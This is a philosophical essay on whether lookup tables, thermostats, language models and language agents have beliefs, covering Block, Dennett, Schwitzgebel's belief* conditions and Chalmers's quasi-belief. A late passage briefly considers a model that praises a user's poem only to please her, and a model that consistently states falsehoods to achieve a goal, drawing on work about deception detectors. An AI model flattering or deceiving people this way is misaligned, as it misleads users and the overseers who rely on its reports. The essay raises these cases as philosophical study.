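Ned Block described the best-known system of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was attacking a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge from the definition and considered the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever.

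His machine stores every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The programmers might write these replies by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the user types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The user then types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

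The argument runs:

1. If thinking is just the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks, then every conceivable system with that capacity thinks.
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a complete list of the sensible ones is conceivable.
3. A machine that did nothing but search this list would have the capacity.
4. Such a machine would not think.
5. Therefore thinking is not just this capacity, and whether a system thinks depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

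Block's argument applies to belief once we add that something that doesn't think has no beliefs. Block also extends the argument from typing to behaviour in general. If a robot's eyes delivered pictures made of black and white dots, it could see only finitely many sequences of pictures in a lifetime, and programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man called Jones who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only passing each grandmaster's moves to the other. Similarly, if the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. His underlying reason is that its processing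 is too simple, though he admits he can't say much about what it lacks.

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson offer a more specific reason in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. A person's thoughts on Tuesday depend on her thoughts on Monday and what has happened to her since. In the machine, Tuesday's replies were already on the list on Monday. The past determines which entry the machine uses but doesn't affect the entry's contents. Part of believing that if P then Q is tending to conclude Q when you come to believe P, but no entry in the list produces another. They also answer the objection that we can't trust our intuitions about such a far-fetched machine. We already say that someone who can find square roots only by looking them up in a table doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

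### How big the table would be

Block roughly estimated the size of his list. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences at about 10³⁰. Block arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of these. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

A similar calculation shows that a language model is not a table of this kind. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible conversations of 1,000 tokens is

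50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. That is too little space for a table of all three-token strings, even at one bit per entry, because there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ of them. Most of the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 tokens are gibberish, but even if only two continuations made sense at each step, there would still be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, conversations, which is far too many to store.

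So the model has to compute its replies, using the same weights even for conversations nobody has had before. The weights are a vastly shorter description of its behaviour than the full list would be, so they meet Dennett's compression test. A model may have memorised some passages from its training data, and it is more like Block's machine when it recites one, but it can't have memorised a reply to everything.

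This doesn't answer Block, because his first premise concerns what thinking is. One conceivable exception would refute the claim that thinking is just a capacity to respond sensibly, even if nobody could build it. Dispositionalists can't easily object to this standard, since Schwitzgebel also uses examples that are conceivable but physically impossible. Block adds that his machine might not be physically impossible. If matter were infinitely divisible, the list could fit inside a head. A much smaller list, helped by some of Weizenbaum's tricks, might also do as well as most people, since people misread questions and get bored.

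### What the three accounts must say about the machine

A narrow dispositionalist has to say that Block's machine has beliefs, at least once it controls a robot body. The robot would act just as Aunt Bertha does, so it would fit Stalnaker's formula as well as she does. The dispositionalist might object that the list runs out after an hour. Block replies that people die too, and that the programmers could make the list long enough for any lifespan. So the dispositionalist has to either accept the machine as a believer or add a condition about what goes on inside it.

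A liberal dispositionalist can say that the machine is not a full believer because it feels no surprise and has no silent thoughts. But she can't learn this from its behaviour, since it would report surprise whenever Aunt Bertha would. She has to infer it from how the machine works. That inference is consistent with constitutive indifference, because the mechanism is only evidence that the experience is missing, and the missing experience is what counts against the machine. She might also argue that the machine lacks the cognitive dispositions, since nothing in it moves from one belief to another. But Schwitzgebel defines those dispositions ultimately in terms of behaviour and experience. If we leave experience out, as his term belief* does, the machine believes* everything that Aunt Bertha believes.

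Interpretivists of Dennett's kind seem to be in the same position as narrow dispositionalists, because anyone who can predict Aunt Bertha by asking what she believes and wants can also predict the machine that way. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, accepts that the machine is a thinker on her version of interpretivism, and argues that we should distrust the intuition that it isn't. According to Block, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper in 1978 by adding a requirement that an intelligent system avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed. The lookup machine would fail this test, but the test concerns how the machine works as well as what it does. Cameron reports that in 2009 Dennett also offered a strategy like hers, accepting such systems as thinkers and discrediting the intuition against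 them.

Cameron's response is consistent but hard to accept, because Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson have given a reason for the intuition that doesn't depend on the machine's strangeness. People normally expect someone's beliefs to result from her earlier beliefs and what has happened to her, but nothing in the table results from anything that has happened to the machine.

### A body steered from Mars

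In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, whose nerves are linked by radio to a computer on Mars. Martians have filled the computer with conditionals that specify what a typical human would do given any history and present stimulation. Peacocke called the body "just a Martian marionette". His reason, which Cameron quotes, is that no states of the body and the computer are related to one another as belief, experience, memory and intention normally are.

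This objection is much like the one about the lookup machine, because a list of conditionals for every possible history is a lookup table. The three accounts therefore have the same implications in both cases. Narrow dispositionalists and interpretivists must count the body together with its computer as a believer, and liberal dispositionalists can object only that the combined system has no experience.

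The distance to Mars makes no difference. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, suggests shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the skull, which ought not to change anyone's opinion of the body's mental life. He also raises a problem for the view that the Martians' intentions matter. An interpreter would have to find out whether the Martians were thinkers before she could decide whether the body was one. But the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and so on, so she might never be able to decide.

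The case would be different if Martians watched events on Earth and chose each of the body's movements as it happened, like the scientists who control Egan's robot. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies only because someone at the other end hears the questions, so the capacity to reply doesn't belong to the radio. A dispositionalist can say the same about a body with live operators. Its dispositions belong to the body and the operators together, and any experiences are the operators' own. An interpretivist can also take the intentional stance toward the combined system. To say this, they have to decide where the system begins and ends, but they don't need a rule about its inner workings. But a Martian who makes the body say "I'm hungry" is playing a part, and need not be hungry or believe that he is.

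### An actor who never leaves the role

Suppose an actor who finds plaid dungarees hideous takes the part of someone who loves them. She wears them every day, praises them to strangers, and stays in the role for the rest of her life. A dispositionalist can easily explain an ordinary actor, whose real opinion is only masked during the play and who will throw the dungarees away when it closes. The permanent actor never leaves the role, so she never reveals her real opinion in this way.

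Two combinations of belief and desire fit everything she does. Either she thinks the dungarees are lovely and has ordinary desires, or she thinks they are hideous and wants above all to seem to love them. Block calls people like her perfect actors and credits Hilary Putnam with using them against behaviourism. A narrow dispositionalist can look for a possible situation in which the two combinations would lead to different behaviour. For instance, if someone offered her a pill that would remove her wish to stay in the role, she might then give the dungarees away. If there is no such situation, the narrow dispositionalist has no basis for saying she is only acting. An interpretivist would probably choose the simpler interpretation, that she loves the dungarees, or say that there is no fact of the matter, as Dennett did about Ella.

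The liberal dispositionalist has the most natural answer here. If the actor shudders inwardly every morning and thinks how ugly the dungarees are, she lacks an important part of the profile for believing that they are lovely. Schwitzgebel expects people to be reluctant to ascribe a belief to someone whose private experience contradicts it. If her feelings have gradually come to match her role, there is little reason left to say she is only acting.

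This case gives us reason to doubt some of the particular beliefs we ascribe to the actor, but not that she is a believer. She has to recognise dungarees and know what an admirer of them would say, so she has many beliefs on any of these accounts. Block says it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent. His own machine isn't an actor, because it has no mental states to pretend with. Language models also play parts, but it is less clear who or what the actor would be.

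### Solid wood and missing experience

Schwitzgebel imagines a physically impossible object, made entirely of undifferentiated balsa wood, that outwardly acts and reacts just like a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. He says that behaviourists and interpretivists like Dennett and Davidson must accept that it has the belief. So must narrow dispositionalists, whose definition also leaves out what is inside. On his own account, the object would also need to have the right experiences, and if it had them, it would have the belief.

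The balsa wood is a better test than Block's machine of the claim that architecture doesn't matter, because nobody wrote its replies in advance and nobody controls it. If someone insults it on Monday, it is cold to her on Tuesday, though nothing inside it has changed to record the insult. Gilbert Ryle could have accepted this, since he held that having a disposition is not being in any particular state. Many others will think that something in the wood must explain the difference between Monday and Tuesday. We doubt that Block's machine thinks because we know exactly how it works, whereas we can't imagine how the wood works, which makes the intuition that it has no beliefs hard to assess.

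A philosophical zombie behaves like a person but has no conscious experience. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss a zombie that is an exact physical duplicate of a person. Its brain stores and processes information just as the person's does, so even a representationalist should accept that it is built the right way to have beliefs. Narrow dispositionalists and interpretivists must say that it believes everything the person does. Schwitzgebel says it is at best an in-between case of belief. He expects people's intuitions about zombies to differ, but thinks they would be less willing to ascribe the belief to someone with the wrong experiences than to a zombie. His examples are a person who looks at plaid dungarees and feels only delight, or hears only the sound of a trumpet.

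The liberal account requires that someone who believes the Earth is oblate would be surprised to see a photograph in which it was shaped like an egg. It doesn't require the belief to have its own feeling. The account is therefore compatible with Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's point that believing that two is the smallest prime doesn't feel any different from believing that the Earth is oblate, which one might take to show that belief has nothing to do with experience.

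Schwitzgebel faces a more serious problem from his own argument that we need one word for what Trina and Jordan share. A zombie would return an unwanted present just as Trina would, so we would also want a word for what it shares with her. He provides one, belief*, and says that he has no strong objection to defending a purely behavioural account on practical grounds. His remaining reason for requiring experience is that we also care about what our friends think and feel in private. That is a good reason to distinguish the two states, but it doesn't settle which one we should call "belief".

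### The thermostat

A thermostat is a difficult case because it does so little. It turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. Stalnaker's formula, taken literally, fits the thermostat well. If it wants the room to be at twenty degrees and believes that the room is colder, it should turn on the heating, and it does. A narrow dispositionalist must therefore either accept it as a very simple believer or say how many beliefs and desires a system needs before it has any. The liberal dispositionalist can reply that the thermostat matches hardly any of the profile for believing that a room is cold. For example, it doesn't expect frost on the window, and it isn't surprised when someone takes off a coat.

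Dennett eventually accepted that thermostats have extremely thin beliefs. He had been more cautious in *Intentional Systems* (1971), where he called anything an intentional system if one can successfully take the intentional stance toward it, whether or not it really has beliefs (quoted in Stich 2011, *Dennett on Intentional Systems*). He also said that people seldom predict a computer from its physics because there are far too many variables to calculate. But anyone can predict a thermostat from its setting. So an interpretivist who wants to exclude thermostats can require that the intentional stance give predictions we couldn't easily get another way.

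The thermostat could also be described as a lookup table with two entries. But we can deny that it has beliefs without a special rule about lookup tables, because its behaviour already falls far short of a believer's.

### Adding a condition about the inside

The simplest way to deal with Block's and Peacocke's examples is to keep the original definition of belief and add that the behaviour must not come from a lookup table or an outside controller. Byrne explains that an interpretivist could do this by telling her ideal interpreter about any inner facts that count against treating something as a believer.

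Block says that anyone who adds such a condition has given in. He uses "psychologism" for the view that intelligence depends partly on how a system processes information, and a ban on lookup tables is a requirement about processing. He is right that the repair gives up architecture indifference in its strict form. But what remains is very close to it. Let L stand for "the system works by a lookup table or under outside control". Suppose D, the complete description of the system's dispositions, includes everything that the account requires for believing P. On the repaired account,

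P(B | D, A) = P(not L | D, A).

This probability is 1 for every architecture A that rules out L, and 0 for every architecture that involves L. Once we know that a system isn't a table or a puppet, nothing else about its architecture makes any difference.

The reply to the eliminativist survives with this small change. A network with distributed storage has no list of replies, so if human memory turned out to be such a network, people would still have beliefs. The repaired account does imply that people would have no beliefs if their brains turned out to be lookup tables. Here the size of the table finally matters, because no brain has room for 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. (Block isn't sure what he would say if people did work like his machine, and allows that he might then have to call it intelligent.)

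Block's own position rules out little more than the repaired account does. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. His psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour.

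It is harder to say what else the condition should exclude. Block describes a robot whose computer calculates the movement of every particle in your body, or the activity of every neuron, and makes the robot do whatever you would do. It uses no table, and nobody controls it. Block believes this robot doesn't think, but he admits his case is incomplete. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson consider a robot controlled by the population of China, with each citizen doing the job of one neuron by telephone. They are willing to say this system has beliefs. They suggest that a microbe-sized philosopher travelling through a human brain might also conclude, wrongly, that nothing there was thinking. The balsa wood satisfies the condition as well. Excluding all these systems would require a much stronger condition, which may also exclude Block's Martians.

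Block raises a dilemma for Dennett's requirement that a system avoid an exponential explosion. If the system only has to postpone the explosion until the conversation is over, some version of the lookup machine might qualify. If it must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also work only because the problems are short enough. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's explanation suggests a better condition, that a system's later states must depend in the right way on its earlier ones. This condition is not ad hoc, because it gives a reason for excluding the lookup machine.

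This condition does not obviously exclude language models, although their weights stay fixed during a conversation and only the text in the context window changes. In Block's machine, the conversation so far only selects an entry from a table. A language model computes each token from what the user and the model have already written, so something the user said at the start can affect every later step. If the program always picks the most likely token, the reply to every possible text is settled in advance, as it is in the table. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson reject this as a reason to deny that something thinks, because if determinism is true, everything people will ever do is settled in advance too.

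## Whether these accounts make belief in language models too cheap

Language models are harder to exclude from the class of believers than Block's lookup machine, and one could take this as a reason to reject dispositionalism and interpretivism altogether. The objection, which we can call the overascription argument, runs:

1. If believing is having the right dispositions, or behaving in the right pattern, then language models have beliefs.
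2. Language models do not have beliefs.
3. Therefore believing is not having the right dispositions or behaving in the right pattern.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep these accounts has to reject a premise. Some philosophers accept that language models have beliefs, while others deny that models have the dispositions that belief requires. One could also concede that the accounts don't describe belief and use a new word for what they do describe.

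People who complain that belief has become "too cheap" may have any of these things in mind:

- Too many systems have beliefs.
- A single system has too many beliefs.
- Too little follows from having a belief.
- Nothing a system did could show that it lacked the belief.

Someone can make one of these complaints without the others. She might accept that chatbots have beliefs, for example, and still object that a clever interpreter could find a belief to fit whatever a chatbot says. The overascription argument is only about which systems have beliefs, so a reply to it may leave the other complaints unanswered.

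### Accepting that AI systems have beliefs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI systems already have beliefs according to almost every leading theory of belief. Their main examples are language agents, programs that use a language model to observe, remember and plan. In 2023 Park and colleagues built several that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds a sentence to the agent's memory file for each thing the agent observes, then uses the language model to pick out important memories, draw general conclusions from them, and plan the next day.

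One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them all, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little besides the party connects these conversations. The agent also fits Stalnaker's formula well, since it acts in ways that would bring about a successful party if what it has recorded about the town is true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable version of narrow dispositionalism or interpretivism implies that language agents have beliefs.

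This example doesn't show that dispositionalists make belief unusually cheap. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the agent's belief that P is its having a sentence with that content in its memory file. An engineer could read the sentence, delete it without touching the others, and check whether the program retrieved it for a particular plan. The agent therefore comes much closer than Network A to having propositional modularity, and a representationalist has some reason to call it a believer too. (The language model inside it still stores what it learned in training in a distributed way.)

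Lederman and Mahowald make the case for attributing beliefs to language models without a memory file. Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to describe Lu. It might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation of this answer would include the model's training data and weights, but nobody could use it to predict what the model will say next. It is much easier to assume that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about professors, and the predictions based on this assumption are mostly right.

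The same reasoning excludes simpler programs. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, might fool someone for an hour, but we can predict its mistakes better by treating it as a lookup table than as a believer. An n-gram model, which picks each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in the training text, is also simple enough to understand without attributing beliefs to it.

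One might object that a system could then lose its beliefs merely because someone found an easier way to predict it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is unlikely to happen to language models, because predicting a model from researchers' accounts of its internals is about as hard as predicting a person from neuroscience. An interpretivist can also give Dennett's answer about the Martians, that a real pattern in behaviour remains real even if someone can predict the behaviour without using it.

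Lederman and Mahowald give a separate argument based on new names. A model can write a story about Robespierre in which he is called "Marion Starlight", a name that no one had used for him before. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a new name must intend to refer to someone with it. If models have intentions, this case needs no special explanation. If they don't, we need either a new theory of names or a reason to deny that the name refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, though they are also somewhat sympathetic to denying that the name refers. They conclude only that an interpretivist has a good case for saying that models have beliefs.

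Cappelen and Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Goldstein and Levinstein describe the argument in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Cappelen and Dever don't start from any theory of belief, but argue directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. If that is right, the second premise of the overascription argument is false whatever belief turns out to be. But a sceptic will probably reply that a model answers questions only in the sense that an automated telephone line does. Ruling this out requires saying what answering a question involves, which is hard to do without some view about belief.

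### Whether a model's outputs are actions

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but that it is an open question whether models have the dispositions to act that belief requires. For an interpretivist, a system can have beliefs only if it also has desires, as in Stalnaker's formula. So a model could contain an accurate representation of Paris and still have no beliefs about it, if its behaviour were too disorganised to serve any goals.

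Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the worry that a model that only produces text does not act. They argue that a person who could only type would still have beliefs and desires, and they note that some models already control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can find a bag of crisps among other objects and pick it up with a robotic arm.

Their evidence that producing text can be a way of pursuing goals comes partly from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) had two versions of ChatGPT play both roles. The older one, which they call ChatGPT-3, tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4 did not change its offers, but as responder it tended to ask for a smaller share if it had already played the proposer.

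These results show that a model's experience of one role can affect how it plays the other, which is some evidence of planning. The model's goal is still unclear, because it could make a larger offer to be fair or to avoid a refusal. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive, and propose repeating such games with different prompts to see whether a model keeps to the same strategy.

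Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write and correct code in many files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this by the agent's beliefs about the code and its goals. One complication Goldstein and Levinstein mention is that these goals come from the user's instructions. This doesn't seem very serious, since a builder gets her goals from a client and still has beliefs about the house. They also point out that many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, and that training may produce competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of goals. The worry they take most seriously is that small changes in wording can change what a model does.

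A 2018 argument by the philosopher Grace Helton raises a different doubt. She holds that a person who has a belief is obliged to change it when she gets strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what she can't do. It follows that someone who can't change a belief doesn't really have it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to change any belief.

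Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models learn from the text in their context windows. If a model says that a shop is open and the user then shows it a notice that the shop has closed down, the model can change its answer, but it will usually go back to its old answer in a new conversation without the notice. They compare this with human forgetting, but people who forget a correction don't usually return to exactly where they started. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that Helton's argument might leave models with only momentary beliefs, because whatever lasts between conversations does not respond to evidence.

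### The conditions for belief\*

Schwitzgebel offers a more detailed test. On his own account of belief, we can't tell whether a language model believes anything without knowing whether it has the right kind of experiences. But people will want to talk about what a model "thinks" or "knows" long before anyone settles that question, and he proposes belief\* for this purpose. He says that a language model might believe\* P if:

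1. it would consistently output P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks it directly;
2. it would often output P when P is relevant to something else it is writing, for example because P supports a conclusion that someone has asked about;
3. it would rarely deny P, rarely produce text that would amount to a claim of ignorance if a person wrote it, and rarely deny what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs\*;
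4. when P and its other beliefs\* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it would commonly output Q or enter a state that makes it easier to output Q later;
5. these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

Suppose P is that Paris is the capital of France. A model that believes\* this will say so when asked, and will mention Paris when a user asks where the French ministries are. It won't say that the capital is Lyon, or that it doesn't know. If the user says her hotel is in the capital of France, it will plan her trip around Paris. It will keep doing all this unless she gives it a reason to think the capital has moved.

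Schwitzgebel found that the models available in early 2025 did not generally meet these conditions. On 11 March 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron. It then explained that manganese has atomic number 25, so the element must have number 27, "which is iron". Finally, it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it got the question right or simply wrong. He also asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. It sometimes chose one, sometimes the other, and sometimes neither until he pressed it.

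The answer about manganese is the better evidence. It contradicts itself within a few lines, so it fails both the first and third conditions. A person who preferred waffles on Monday and eggs on Tuesday would also have no settled belief about which was better, but nobody would doubt that she had beliefs about other things. Both trials were informal and used models that are now old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models, so we can't tell from these results whether current models have these beliefs\*. If a newer model reliably gave cobalt and drew the right conclusions from it, it would have the belief\* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lacked.

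Schwitzgebel granted that even the models of that time were very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and that this stability was probably good enough for belief\*. He doesn't want to set the standard too high, because people are inconsistent too. He expects no sharp line between a model's beliefs\* and its "wobbly responding". Whether a model fits well enough depends on why someone is asking, as it did with the child who had read about the Pilgrims.

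Schwitzgebel's liberal dispositionalism does not commit him to saying that language models have beliefs in the full sense. A liberal dispositionalist can reject the first premise of the overascription argument, because a model without experience would be like the zombie. Schwitzgebel would call it at best an in-between believer, even if it were a perfect example of a believer\*. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this makes belief depend too much on consciousness. They say that if an advanced alien species visited us, we could know that its members had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would know only that they had beliefs\*.

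He also predicts that people will eventually stop pronouncing the asterisk. If a robot nurse always goes straight to the right drawer for a patient's pills, it will be awkward to keep adding that it doesn't literally believe the pills are there. "Believe" may then come to mean what "believe\*" means now. The sentence "robots have beliefs" would be true in that future language, but this wouldn't show that someone who denies it today is mistaken, because she is using the word in its present sense.

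### Quasi-belief

Chalmers avoids the overascription argument by making no claim about belief. In a talk, Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Let I(S, P) mean that system S is interpretable as believing P, in that the interpretation makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict it. An interpretivist holds that

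S believes P if and only if I(S, P).

Chalmers stipulates that

S quasi-believes P if and only if I(S, P).

If a model can be interpreted as believing that Paris is the capital of France but doesn't really believe it, interpretivism is wrong. Such a model wouldn't prove Chalmers wrong, because he has only defined "quasi-believing" something as being interpretable as believing it. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) finds Chalmers's terms useful because they let him say that Anthropic's model Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare without saying that it has beliefs like a person's.

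The prefix "quasi" can be misleading, because a model that quasi-believes P may also really believe P, just as a coin that is at least fifty years old may be a hundred. People have quasi-beliefs too, since they can be interpreted as having beliefs. Chalmers's definition leaves open whether real belief requires anything more, for models and people alike.

This neutrality is a problem for anyone who wants to use interpretivism against the eliminativist. The reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon relied on the pattern in people's behaviour. If that pattern guarantees only quasi-belief, the reply shows only that people would still have quasi-beliefs if human memory turned out to be a distributed network, which an eliminativist could accept. So an interpretivist can't attribute only quasi-belief to machines but belief to people unless she can say what people have in addition to the pattern.

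### Too many believers

Anyone who uses the overascription argument has to give a reason for thinking that language models have no beliefs, and the reason must not apply to people. One possible reason is that a model doesn't store beliefs as separate items, but people may not either. Another is that a model isn't conscious, but a liberal dispositionalist can agree with that and keep the account. A third is that a model's answers are too unreliable, but anyone who says this is already judging the model by its dispositions.

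DeVita (2026) offers a different reason in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*. According to DeVita, when people say that someone believes or wants something, they are referring to states of a living creature's mind and brain. Applying these words to AI systems suggests that the systems have the same kinds of states, which they don't. DeVita's examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that "wants" to find dust and the chess computer Deep Blue, which might just be processing data about transitions between positions rather than pondering its moves.

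The example of Deep Blue is less persuasive than it looks. We can also describe a grandmaster's neurons as passing signals to one another, and this doesn't show that she isn't pondering her move. Such a description would count against Deep Blue only if belief had to involve brain processes, and then Schwitzgebel's alien could have no beliefs about dungarees. The robot vacuum is a better example, but an interpretivist can deny that it has beliefs for the same reason as a thermostat, because its behavior is easy to predict from its design.

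DeVita also says that people evolved to read the minds of creatures with similar brains, and that this ability misfires when a machine produces fluent text. DeVita cites a study in which people began to see more agency in a language model after as few as three of its outputs. This is a good reason not to trust first impressions, but interpretivists don't rely on them. Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA would have beliefs even if it convinced everyone who talked to it, because beliefs don't explain its behaviour well.

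It would also be hard to replace belief with a concept that fewer systems satisfy. DeVita proposes describing AI systems by neutral diagrams called cognitive graphs. In a "K-state", which is meant to resemble knowledge, a query leads the system to the relevant stored information, which leads to an output. In a "B-state", which resembles belief, the output also has a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. In a "D-state", which resembles desire, the system ranks possible outputs by some goal. These descriptions avoid psychological words, but a railway timetable program that looks up the next train to Leeds would seem to be in a K-state. The program would fail most of Schwitzgebel's conditions, because it can't do anything else with the fact that the train leaves at noon.

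It would be a problem if these accounts treated systems alike when the differences between them matter. The number of believers isn't a problem in itself, since nobody thinks that the great number of fish counts against their having beliefs. Dispositionalists and interpretivists can describe many of the differences that matter, because a timetable program, a chatbot and a coding agent behave very differently. They have more trouble with systems that behave alike but differ inside. Anyone who thinks that these internal differences are essential to belief has a reason to reject the accounts that doesn't depend on language models.

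### Too many beliefs in one system

A model that believes\* Paris is the capital of France will also deny that Paris is the capital of Spain, Peru or Japan, so it seems to have a belief\* about every country. But people's beliefs about the number of planets multiplied in the same way, and Schwitzgebel can again say that these are overlapping descriptions of one set of dispositions and don't need to be counted.

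The objection that these accounts attribute belief too easily would be more serious if a model that contradicted itself counted as having two contradictory beliefs. An interpreter who took each sentence at face value would have to say that it had both. But on Schwitzgebel's conditions, a model that often asserted P and often denied it would believe\* neither P nor its opposite, so inconsistency reduces the number of beliefs\* it has.

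A harder problem is that different sets of beliefs may fit the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. People can infer what a dog believes about unattended food from its behaviour because they can safely assume it wants to eat. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. If a user shows a model her poem and it tells her the poem is very good, it may believe this and want to be accurate, or it may believe the poem is bad and want to please her.

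To find out what a person believes, we would look for an action that didn't depend on what she said, such as Joe's trip to the fridge once his guest had left. A model that only converses gives us no comparable evidence, since almost all of its actions are statements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that if a model says a poem is good and later says it is bad, it is not obvious which statement we should treat as its real belief.

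This doesn't give the model too many beliefs, because no sensible interpreter would ascribe both at once. It means there may be no fact about what the model believes, as Dennett said of Ella. Observing more of the model's behaviour can narrow the possibilities. The user might tell the model that she will be pleased only if it finds faults, or ask it to choose poems for a competition without mentioning that one of them is hers. If it still favours her poem, it is less likely to be only trying to please her.

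Schwitzgebel's conditions don't mention desires, so he doesn't have to choose between these interpretations. But a model that always said something false to achieve some goal could meet all five conditions, and so believe\* what it said, if it was consistent and reasoned as though the falsehood were true. This case resembles the permanent actor, but here Schwitzgebel can't appeal to her private shudder, because he defined belief\* without experience. He could add conditions about the model's goals, but then an interpreter would need evidence about what those goals were.

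### How much follows from a belief

Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that their claim is modest. On many philosophical views, rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs, so having beliefs doesn't make something likely to become superintelligent. Interpretivism also doesn't require consciousness for belief, so on that view a language model could have beliefs whether or not it is conscious.

Saying that a robot believes\* something can still let us predict a good deal about what it will do. Schwitzgebel imagines that someone secretly moves the pills while the robot nurse is out of the room, a setup similar to the false-belief task that psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. If the robot believes\* that the pills are still in the old drawer, it will go there at pill time and tell others to look there. When it finds the drawer empty, it will ask whether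 anyone has moved the pills, then look elsewhere or call for help rather than hold out an empty hand to the patient. We can predict all of this from one short ascription, whereas a robot that simply drove to the same drawer every day would do only the first part.

DeVita calls explanations in terms of quasi-belief "hollow", because they use the words of psychology without the thinking, experience or content that usually go with them. But quasi-belief is defined exactly as interpretivists define belief. If a model's belief about Lu lets us predict what it will say about office hours, so does its quasi-belief. So if explanations in terms of quasi-belief are hollow, interpretivists' explanations of human behaviour must be hollow too. DeVita would need to argue that explanations of people's behaviour give us more than prediction, such as information about what happens in their brains, which leads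 back to the old dispute about whether beliefs are inner causes.

DeVita's better point is that psychological words could distract researchers from states in AI systems that have no human counterpart. Researchers could miss such states if they looked only for quasi-beliefs, but Chalmers's definition doesn't require them to search so narrowly. DeVita also allows that cognitive graphs and quasi-beliefs may be compatible.

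Other philosophers think quite a lot follows. On some theories, a person's life goes better for her when she gets what she wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini combine these theories with the claim that language agents have desires, and infer that the agents may have lives that can go well or badly. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think the possibility should affect how people treat such systems.

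Arguing from desires to wellbeing is risky if desires are so easy to have. The philosophers who first said that satisfying desires is good for someone were probably thinking of people who long for things and are disappointed when they don't get them. A sentence in a file that makes a program send out invitations may be a desire on Stalnaker's formula, but it is much less obvious that satisfying it is good for the program. This is a reason to argue separately that such desires matter for wellbeing, but it doesn't show that the program has no beliefs or desires.

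### What would count against an ascription

Schwitzgebel's conditions rule out some belief ascriptions on the basis of what a model does. Ascriptions compatible with any behavior would be hard to take seriously. He used the conditions to conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no belief\* about which element is two to the right of manganese. They also imply that a model would lose a belief\* if its answers began to change without new evidence.

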